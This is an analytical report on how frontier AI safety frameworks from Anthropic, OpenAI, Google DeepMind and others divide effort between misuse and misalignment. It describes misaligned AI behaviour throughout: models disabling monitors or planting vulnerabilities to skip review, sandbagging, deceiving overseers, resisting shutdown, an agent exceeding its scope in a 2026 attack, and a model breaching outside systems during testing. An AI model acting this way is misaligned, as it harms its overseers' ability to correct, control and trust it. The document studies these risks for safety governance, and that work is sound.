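# How frontier safety frameworks divide effort between misuse and misalignment risks

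## What safety frameworks are and which risks they cover

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will find, assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. The titles vary (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework), but the contents are similar enough to compare. Most companies limit their frameworks to very large harms. Anthropic (2023), which published the first framework, focused it on harms on the scale of "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" and left bias, misinformation and privacy to its other safety work.

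Harm on that scale could come from misuse or misalignment. In misuse, a person uses a model for a harmful purpose. For example, someone with a little training in biology might get a chatbot to coach him through making a dangerous virus. Misalignment is a model's disposition to act in ways its developer did not intend. For example, a model working on a company's own software might disable a security monitor that nobody told it to touch, because doing so speeds up the job, even though no one intends harm. A company has limited staff, chips and time for prevention, so it has to decide, openly or by default, how much goes to each risk. Despite the length of the frameworks, it is hard to establish how companies currently divide this effort and what evidence could justify the division.

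### Frontier models and their weights

General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering chemistry questions, and frontier models are the most capable of them at a given time. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts. Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "most capable", so the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, singles out developers that use an extraordinarily high amount of computing power and take in over $500 million a year.

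Such a model is a very large network of simple processing units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between them, and the numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests. In 2023 Anthropic thought this retraining would almost certainly cost less than 1 percent of the original training. Frameworks therefore cover theft of the weights as well as misuse by customers. Some developers release their weights publicly, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that nobody can undo such a release.

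### From a feared harm to a decision

Companies follow much the same basic procedure. In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), for example, Google DeepMind starts from a severe harm, such as an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and works out the main routes by which a model could lead to it. It then sets a capability threshold, which is the smallest set of abilities a model would need before the risk becomes serious without extra safeguards. A model reaches DeepMind's CBRN threshold when it can help a poorly resourced attacker enough to substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties.

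Testing takes time, and models keep improving between rounds of tests, so developers set a warning point below the threshold itself. In 2023, Anthropic said it would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power that training would have required without any improvement in methods. It would set the warning point a factor of six below the level of concern. A model just under the warning point at one test could have at most four times as much effective compute at the next, which leaves a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, for training that continues while staff run the tests. In the version history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to provide the sixfold gap, because its techniques could not yet give confident predictions of that kind.

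If a model triggers a warning, the company analyses the risk and applies safeguards. Some protect the weights from theft. Others apply to the product customers use: training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring for abuse. The company then decides whether to go ahead. At DeepMind, a corporate governance body reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The model goes into general release only if the body finds the argument adequate. If safeguards fall short, DeepMind's plan "may involve" pausing deployment or development. Anthropic's original framework was firmer and committed the company to pausing.

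The safety case comes from older safety-critical industries, where engineers use it throughout a system's life to think about how to reduce hazards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases, criticises AI developers and researchers for using them mainly to justify a finished model at release.

Not every framework has all of these parts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks. All twelve included deployment safeguards and eleven included protection of the weights, but only nine included capability thresholds and eight included conditions for halting development.

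### Ability, uplift and propensity

Frameworks usually measure misuse risk by uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of causing harm compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Anthropic's 2023 policy describes an experiment that would measure uplift directly. Researchers take people with about as much expertise as a real attacker, give the model to one group but not another, and compare how often each succeeds. The result depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic chose search engines and textbooks and excluded other companies' language models. Otherwise, each company could cite its rivals' dangerous products as proof that its own provided no uplift, which Anthropic called a "race to the bottom".

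Uplift concerns a model's ability, which is reasonable to assess for misuse because the bad intention comes from the user, and a developer with millions of users can assume that a few of them have it. With misalignment, any bad inclination would have to be the model's own, so a developer also needs to know the model's propensity, or what it tends to do. Two models may be equally able to sabotage their developer but differ in whether they tend to try. Propensity is harder to base a rule on, and capability thresholds remain the core of most frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in the passage METR reproduces, requires companies to define their risk tiers by capabilities but makes propensities optional.

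The two risks can also arise in different places. An outside attacker needs access to the model, either through a product or by stealing it. A misaligned model could do damage during internal deployment, when the company that built it uses it for its own work, perhaps months before any customer sees it. Anthropic recognized this early and promised, for models at its next safety level, to log all internal use, keep the logs for at least 30 days, and monitor them for both harmful use by people and unexpected attempts by the model to act in the real world.

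### The first frameworks, 2023 to 2025

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first in September of that year. Anthropic modeled its "AI Safety Levels" on the biosafety levels of American laboratories and placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

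Anthropic's first policy set one threshold for misuse and one for autonomy, but nearly all its safeguards for releasing a level 3 model were aimed at human misuse. Before release, Anthropic would have experts try to extract weapons knowledge from the model, run classifiers over its traffic, restrict sensitive abilities to vetted users, and patch newly found ways around its refusals. The company also thought a level 3 model was unlikely to survive on its own in the outside world, and said its security measures were mainly meant to prevent theft. An "affirmative case" that a model would not try to undermine its developer's safety measures appeared only in a tentative sketch of level 4.

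The tests, however, were more developed for autonomy than for misuse, which makes it harder to claim that the policy was simply about misuse. For misuse, Anthropic had a three-stage plan for working out what to test. For autonomy, it described five sample tasks in detail, including planting a hidden behaviour in an open-source language model and writing a worm that spreads across a poorly defended network. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and met the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. But these tests, too, measured ability. Anthropic wanted the test model trained to be as helpful as possible so that it would not refuse, so a pass would show that the model could do such things when told to. Anthropic left the question of whether a model would do them unasked for later.

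OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a "beta" of its Preparedness Framework. It tracked four categories (cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy) and graded each from low to critical. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if it scored high or below. The first three categories describe things people might do with a model. The framework describes autonomy first as a way for "actors" to run misuse at scale, and then mentions self-improvement and a model stealing its own weights. OpenAI asked for dependable evidence of alignment only for models whose abilities reached the critical grade. The evidence had to show that a model would not start critically dangerous tasks without instruction.

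Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, went furthest in this direction. It covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, and defined autonomy as a kind of potential misuse. The concern about a model able to rent hardware and run copies of itself was what bad actors might do with it. The framework listed misaligned AI as a possible future addition.

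Version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework, published in February 2025, still "primarily addresses misuse risk" but added an exploratory section on deceptive alignment, in which AI systems purposefully undermine human control. The misuse section has five thresholds, each with a recommended level of security. The deceptive alignment section has two, which concern whether a model can reason well enough about its own situation, and act stealthily enough, to get around its overseers. At the lower threshold, DeepMind proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. For the higher one, where such a monitor no longer suffices, the entry reads "future work". DeepMind also dropped autonomy as a separate domain, explaining that the misalignment section now covered most of the advanced risk. This mostly reclassified autonomy as a misalignment risk, nine months after the 2024 version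 had counted it as a misuse risk.

In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the policy's requirements had until then taken effect "primarily" because people might misuse models to cause grave harm. The policy also contained a commitment on misalignment, but it applied only at a capability level that no Anthropic model had yet reached.

A framework can say little about misalignment even when the company behind it does a good deal of work on the subject, so the remark doesn't show where the company's work went. It comes from a long assessment of misalignment risk in Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic wrote as practice before any threshold required it, with one internal review and another from METR. The team judged the risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe to be very low but not negligible. It called the document a "risk report" rather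 than a "safety case" because it was not arguing that the risk met a level fixed in advance. OpenAI had similarly described its framework as one piece of a safety programme that included separate work on alignment methods.

Models have since come closer to the thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had still not crossed the relevant threshold, but said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out confidently. It published another sabotage report anyway, and later that month rewrote its policy to center on regular risk reports covering all its deployed models.

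### Who publishes frameworks now

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR listed twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not yet published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

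Zhipu AI, now Z.AI, and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, have since co-written the open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues. It covers misuse and accidents but omits loss of control, on the ground that there is no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes that risk worse. The companion framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI does cover loss of control. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) dates the second version of that companion framework to July 2026.

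Publishing a safety framework is no longer purely voluntary in the United States. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as having passed frontier AI laws too. The frameworks have become more detailed as legal deadlines approached, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that they sometimes still lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

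### What "effort" can mean

Measuring how a company divides its effort between misuse and misalignment requires choosing what to count. The thresholds in its framework are the easiest to count, followed by the tests it runs and the safeguards it applies. Staff, computing power and senior managers' attention are probably closer to what most people mean by effort, but they are much harder to see from outside the company.

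These measures can disagree, even within one document. Anthropic's 2023 policy looks balanced in its level 3 thresholds, but its tests are more detailed for autonomy and its safeguards focus heavily on misuse. A framework is also not a reliable guide to what a company will do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and found their commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to predict a company's decisions or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

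## How misuse and misalignment are defined

Comparing the effort spent on misuse and misalignment requires first deciding which harms belong to each. When Google DeepMind reclassified autonomy, it moved a risk from one category to the other by changing only the definition.

Writers on AI risk distinguish misuse from misalignment in different ways. Some classify a case by who wanted the harm, some by who was working against the developer, and some by which part of the system failed. These criteria often lead to the same classification, but not for a stolen model or one that secretly works for a single executive.

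### Accidents, misuse and structure

Earlier discussions of AI risk usually distinguished misuse from accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described misuse as people using AI unethically, with malicious use as the clearest case. They described accidents as harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. An accident could result from a simple error or from a system pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.

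They complained that both terms direct attention to the last step before the harm. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

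Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a third view, structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings that push even competent, well-meaning people towards risky choices. Under their counterfactual test, the misuse or accident view may be enough if changing one agent's behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the cause is structural. The Uber crash doesn't fit neatly on either side, since leaving the brake on could have saved that victim but the next team would have faced the same pressures. This matters less than it might seem, because they meant structure to complement the other two views, not to divide risks into three separate categories.

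### DeepMind's four areas of risk

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's research plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system at least as good as the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They kept misuse and structural risks but in effect split accidents in two, according to what the AI system knew:

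- Misuse: a user intentionally instructs the AI system to take actions that cause harm, against the developer's intent. For example, a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. For example, it gives confident answers that survive human checking but that it knows to be wrong.
- Mistakes: a short sequence of the system's outputs directly causes harm that the developer did not intend, and the system did not know that it would. For example, an agent running a power grid burns out a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
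- Structural risks: harm arises from the interplay of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. For example, AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities until humanity has gradually lost control.

The scheme sorts harms by the kind of defence that would work against them, which depends mostly on who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse the user is the adversary, and in misalignment the AI is. Shah and colleagues say that these areas overlap and don't cover every harm. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights. In that case, the researchers would start with the safeguards for both misuse and misalignment.

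Shah and colleagues plan only for misuse and misalignment. They exclude mistakes because ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, though they see possible exceptions in military use and in research that accidentally discovers a dangerous technology. They exclude structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily create. So whether their plan covers a disaster caused by an AI agent depends largely on whether the agent knew what it was doing.

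Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly. A harmful output counts as misaligned if it has an "intrinsic reason" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is any factor that the AI system could in principle predict because it is present in the model or its training. The model needn't be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. If a chatbot has no information that a user is at a funeral and jokes about death, the harm has an extrinsic reason, so it counts as a mistake rather than misalignment.

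Misalignment in this sense is much broader than scheming. It includes a lending model that marks down applicants from a minority group, a chatbot that praises an argument because the user has said they like it, and a model that training has led to "honestly believe" that a harmful act is fine. The paper's two tests conflict here, since the lending model meets the intrinsic reason test but few people would call it an adversary. Shah and colleagues separate such cases from the one that worries them most, in which a model pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers don't share and deliberately disempowers people to reach it.

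The intrinsic-reason test depends on which part of the system failed. The developer may have rewarded the wrong thing (specification gaming), or the model may have learned an unintended goal that happened to fit its training (goal misgeneralisation). Shah and colleagues imagine a coding model rewarded for how many of its changes go live. It learns to get changes approved, takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice, and eventually plants a vulnerability that lets it skip review. In principle, an examiner could find this fault by studying the model alone. For misuse, mistakes and structural risks, they would also need to know who is using the model and where.

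### Whose values a harm serves

*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) classified bad outcomes by intent. An outcome is misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its human creators did not, and an accident if the people in power did not want it but it happened through error. Grace argued that these labels are not much help with specific scenarios.

Grace gives the example of Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His company will thrive with it and struggle without it. Such systems also gather resources and influence, and their only real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name. Bob suspects that if this continues, they will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as companies buy petrol vehicles despite climate change. The outcome sounds like misalignment because the resulting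 future serves the AI's strange values, but it also sounds like misuse because it only happened through the knowing choices of people like Bob. For the legislators who left the choice to him, it may have been an accident. Grace concludes that the outcome needed both a misuser and a misaligned AI, and that this is a natural way for things to go wrong in an economy.

Bob's case is also hard to classify under DeepMind's scheme. He never instructs the system to harm anyone, so he isn't clearly a misuser. His refusal alone would change almost nothing, which suggests a structural risk, unless every company buys the same model, in which case aligning that model would have prevented the harm.

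Classifying risks by intent also leaves little room for negligence. In the comments on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader placed negligent but unintended disasters somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, commented that calling something an accident needn't excuse anyone, since the Boeing 737 MAX crashes were accidents and people do blame Boeing for them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who or what bears "primary responsibility", but its definition of misuse still requires people to intend the harm, which excludes negligence.

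### Whose intentions count

Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as going against the developer's intent. These definitions suit a company planning its own defences, but they don't cover harm that the developer intends. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines misuse without reference to the developer's intent, as people applying AI in ways that "violate laws and democratic values". Its examples include censorship, surveillance and personalised propaganda. Under this definition, a developer or a government could be the misuser.

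OpenAI's definition of misalignment is wider too. It covers any behaviour out of line with "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent", including actions for a user that have unintended bad consequences, so many of what DeepMind calls mistakes would count. But values and instructions can conflict, and the definition doesn't settle which behaviour is misaligned when they do. If a government orders a model to write propaganda, for example, the model violates some people's values by complying and its instructions by refusing.

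Another problem is that nobody can observe an intention. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. After a disaster, it is easy to pick whichever meaning makes the result "unintended", and misalignment then becomes an explanation for every failure. Großmann proposes judging a system's actions by what was knowable beforehand, much as courts do in negligence cases. If an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000 and severe harm had followed decades later, that harm would not show that the system had been misaligned. This suggests that developers should write down in advance how their models should behave, as OpenAI does in its published Model Spec.

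### Six cases

Much of the confusion clears up if the user's intent and the model's conduct go on separate axes.

| | Model acts as its developer intended | Model acts in ways its developer did not intend |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless user** | Honest error | Agent that breaks rules to finish a task |
| **Harmful user** | Obedient model under a harmful developer | Jailbroken chatbot; stolen model; model trained to serve one executive |

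Half of these cases would be both misuse and misalignment if misuse meant only a harmful user and misalignment meant only unintended conduct. More careful definitions assign some of these cases to a single category, but they don't do so in the same way. In the next table, the second column applies Grace's definitions, and the third and fourth apply Shah and colleagues' two tests, adversary and intrinsic reason.

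| Case | Who wanted the harm? | Who was working against the developer? | Which part failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user tricks a chatbot into giving weapons advice | The user: misuse | The user: misuse | The model's refusal training: misalignment |
| An agent breaks rules to finish a harmless task | Nobody: accident | The agent: misalignment | The model's training: misalignment |
| An agent burns out a power line that it didn't know was faulty | Nobody: accident | Nobody: mistake | The agent's information: mistake |
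| A thief runs a stolen model | The thief: misuse | The thief: misuse | The company's security: no label |
| A model secretly serves one executive | The executive: misuse | The executive and the model: both | The model's training: misalignment |
| An obedient model serves a harmful developer | The developer: misuse | Nobody: no label | Nothing: no label |

The jailbroken chatbot appears to be a case of misuse, and Shah and colleagues plan for it as such. The model has also done something its developer trained it not to do. If its internal activity shows that it recognised the request as harmful, the case arguably meets their definition of misalignment too.

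Intent is least useful for classifying harm when an agent breaks rules to finish its task. The harm is a side effect that nobody wanted, so it counts as an accident under Grace's definitions. But the agent may know that it is breaking the rules, so what it knew is a better test here than what it wanted. Großmann quotes an agent from METR's investigation of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent recognised that its exploit was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task seemed impossible and its peers were doing the same.

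The power-line case is a mistake only because the agent lacked the information. If the agent had the maintenance records in its files but training had led it to skip them, the reason would be intrinsic to the agent, and the same blackout would count as misalignment.

A thief who steals a model can retrain it to obey him. Google DeepMind's framework counts this as misuse. Version 3.1, from April 2026, describes misuse risk as threat actors causing harm with the critical capabilities of "deployed or exfiltrated models", where exfiltrated means stolen. The thief does misuse the model, but he got it because the company's security failed.

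Suppose an executive secretly has engineers train the company's model to favour his interests while it answers customers normally. If "the developer" means the company, the model is misaligned because it knowingly works against its developer, and a human adversary caused the misalignment. If the executive speaks for the company, the same model is not misaligned, because it is doing what its developer intended.

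DeepMind's four areas don't cover a developer that uses its own obedient model to seize power. This is neither misuse nor misalignment in DeepMind's terms, because neither the developer nor the model acts against the developer's intent. Nobody has made an error, so it isn't a mistake, and it isn't structural because one organisation is plainly at fault. It counts as misuse under Grace's definition, and under OpenAI's if it breaks laws and democratic values. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue more generally that aligned AI can still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse.

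### What the label decides

Companies monitor users for misuse and models for misalignment. Google DeepMind's list of possible misuse safeguards includes account moderation and user verification. Monitoring for misalignment can involve judging the model's behaviour against the user's instructions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly when it does something consequential, such as transferring sensitive data. The monitor reviews the agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation, but a flag does not establish that the user broke any policy. An agent that faithfully carries out a criminal's instructions should pass this check, so detecting misuse requires a separate one.

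The frameworks also apply different safeguards to the two risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists safeguards against malicious users separately from safeguards against a misaligned model. If a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind requires approval of its deployment safeguards only before external release. If a model reaches a threshold for misalignment or machine-learning research, DeepMind also requires that approval before high-risk internal use, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. DeepMind judges that baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, are enough to address insider misuse at its current misuse thresholds.

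Safeguards applied at release cannot prevent harm that occurs during testing. In August 2026, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during internal cyber testing, OpenAI tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the aim as stronger monitoring, alignment and containment "across all stages of the training process". DeepMind notes that security against theft of the weights generally helps with both misuse and misalignment, so its cost cannot be assigned to only one of them.

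Tests for misuse and misalignment differ because they assume different attackers. To test misuse safeguards, a red team plays a malicious customer and tries to get dangerous help from the model. To test defences against misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose that the red team prompt or retrain the model itself to attempt harm, and see how far it gets. Neither test shows whether the model would misbehave unasked. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, explains that researchers test this by giving a model a goal and access to tools or sensitive information, then introducing competing instructions, a threat of shutdown or a chance to evade oversight.

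The evidence a company may cite also depends on whether a risk is classed as misuse or misalignment. When DeepMind assesses misuse, it can consider whether another company's equally capable model has weaker safeguards, because releasing DeepMind's model would then add little risk. It doesn't list this factor when assessing deployment safeguards for misalignment, and considers the model's propensities instead.

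The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body, describes threat modelling as working out how "threat actors might leverage frontier AI" to cause harm. The Forum observes that AI frameworks focus more on misuse than is common in sectors such as aviation, where the main concern is unintentional failure. A method that starts from a hostile person does not obviously cover a model that causes harm without being misused, though the Forum adds that analysts may start from a model's abilities instead.

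Richard Ngo's talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, based on research he did at OpenAI, proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Misusing an AI agent means telling it to carry out a task by itself, and it then looks much like an agent that chose the task. Much of the technical work also overlaps. Monitoring users requires much of the same infrastructure as monitoring models, and searching for a hidden trigger that somebody planted resembles searching for a model that is waiting to change its behaviour. Ngo would treat any group of people and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately as a "misaligned coalition", whoever is in charge of it.

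This definition would cover both the harmful developer and the executive whose model is loyal to him. It works well for monitoring and containment, where the urgent task is to stop the activity. It is less useful afterwards, when the company has to choose between closing an account and retraining a model.

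## Which harms each framework and law puts on each side

Companies reserve their strongest safeguards for the harms their frameworks list, so the lists show where each company has promised to act. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all list biological weapons. They disagree about whether to list cyberattacks, and whether a model that can do AI research is dangerous because of who might use it or because of what the model itself might do. California and the European Union have their own lists, and California's starts at a much lower level of harm.

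### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has a table of four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic gives its own plans and a recommendation for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of AI development.

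Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, for existing kinds of weapon, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. For novel weapons, Anthropic assumes a stronger attacker, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. Such a team would normally have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists to design something with consequences as bad as COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches this second threshold if it can take that specialist's place, from the first design to the release of the weapon.

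The threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" depends on both what a model can do and how people use it. The model must be moderately able to pursue goals by itself and hide what it is doing, and people must rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the model could carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to models working inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

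A model could therefore be above this threshold at one company and below it at another that gives it less access. A developer could also bring a model back under the threshold by taking access away, which wouldn't work for the weapons thresholds because they depend only on the model's abilities. The misalignment threshold also covers sabotage that somebody has deliberately directed the model towards, so it can involve a human wrongdoer.

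Anthropic's last threshold, for automated research, is the only one in the table that clearly belongs to both misuse and misalignment. It covers fields where very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research. Once a model reaches this threshold, Anthropic recommends that its developer argue that neither outside users, including those backed by powerful states, nor employees can use or steal it to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself.

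The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, nuclear weapons or mass manipulation. Anthropic says it wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that its usage policy and research on societal impacts deal with other concerns. It now describes catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". This is vaguer than its 2023 policy, which referred to thousands of deaths, and probably sets a higher bar. A cyberattack could cause enormous damage without reaching it.

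Anthropic's models could still cause harm in this field despite the missing threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found evidence of its models breaching real-world systems during evaluations. Anthropic also has legal duties in this field that go beyond the policy, which it meets through separate documents.

The thresholds also differ in when they apply. Anthropic promises to analyse a newly released model if it is significantly more capable than its predecessors in weapons production, misalignment or automated research. For a model that it uses only internally, the promise covers misalignment and automated research but not weapons. This difference is consistent with where each danger arises, assuming no employee would use the model to build a weapon.

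### Google DeepMind

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, has one group of thresholds for misuse and another that combines machine-learning research with misalignment. Thresholds also come in two grades. "Critical capability levels" are for severe harm, while "tracked capability levels", new in this version, are lower and cover harm that could be significant but not severe.

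The misuse group has critical levels in three domains:

- **CBRN weapons:** the model gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm at a severe scale. A tracked level covers help with attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.
- **Cyber:** the model gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add to the expected harm at a severe scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, with the same result. DeepMind calls this level exploratory.

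Only one threshold in DeepMind's framework is about misalignment alone, a tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness". Situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting it runs in, and stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches this level when it has enough of both that DeepMind can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

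Both critical levels in the combined group concern machine-learning research. DeepMind expects misalignment, misuse and structural risks all to grow at these levels and possibly become severe. Although the group's heading pairs this research with misalignment, DeepMind's reasons for protecting such models from theft are mainly about misuse, since a thief could use one to build still more powerful models.

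DeepMind considers misalignment most dangerous when a model can speed up AI research, and Anthropic when people trust a model with sensitive work. A stealthy model with wide access to a government's computers but little research ability could therefore cross Anthropic's misalignment threshold while reaching only DeepMind's tracked level.

DeepMind has also reclassified risks. Version 2.0 (February 2025) had five misuse thresholds, two of them for machine-learning research, and two more thresholds in a separate section on deceptive alignment. Version 3.1 (April 2026) moves research out of the misuse group and keeps only one threshold for stealth and situational awareness. It has four misuse thresholds and three others. The number of thresholds devoted to misalignment alone fell from two to one, so the group totals don't by themselves show growing attention to misalignment.

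### OpenAI

OpenAI explains in more detail than its rivals how a risk gets onto its list. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, it tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the capability.
3. The harm is severe, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
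4. The harm is new, in the sense that people could not already cause it in the same way with tools such as those available in 2021.
5. The harm is either felt at once or impossible to remedy.

Three categories qualify, and each has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it meaningfully helps people with a basic technical background create a known threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

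The three companies measure this kind of help against different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, with a world with only the best models of 2023. An earlier baseline makes a threshold easier to cross, because everything AI has added since then counts toward it. Fixing the baseline in the past also stops the threshold from rising as capable models spread.

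In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a broad instruction.

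OpenAI treats cyber mainly as misuse but also recognises a danger from the model itself. A model with High cyber ability that can work for a long time without direction might break out of its test environment or get past its monitors, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. At the High threshold, cyber is therefore the only category for which OpenAI's table requires safeguards against misalignment during large-scale internal use. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the attention to internal use a clear improvement on the 2023 version, but considered the suggested safeguards against misalignment inadequate.

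The third tracked category is AI self-improvement. OpenAI says it fears that progress could outpace its oversight practices and that people might lose control of the system as a result.

Most of the other misalignment risks are in a second list, of "research categories". These are capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the five criteria:

- **Long-range autonomy:** the model can carry out a long series of actions, enough for a severe harm such as a major cyberattack, without a human directing it.
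- **Sandbagging:** the model can, and tends to, perform differently on safety or capability tests from how it performs in real use.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation:** the model can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, whether somebody told it to or not.
- **Undermining safeguards:** the model can, and tends to, weaken the protections around it, for example by deceiving its overseers or planting flaws in safety code.
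- **Nuclear and radiological:** the model can meaningfully help someone to create such a threat.

OpenAI defines sandbagging and undermining safeguards partly by a model's propensity, while it defines all the tracked categories by ability. Replication can be either misuse or misalignment, since it includes a model copying itself on a criminal's orders and one doing so unprompted.

OpenAI left long-range autonomy and replication off the tracked list because it thought its threat models for them were not mature enough. That is reasonable for a testing programme, because a threshold is little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But it also favours work on misuse for as long as misuse is easier to measure, however large the two risks are. A risk on the research list can still lead to requirements. OpenAI's possible response to long-range autonomy, for example, is to require a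 report on safeguards against misalignment for any model with a High capability in a tracked category.

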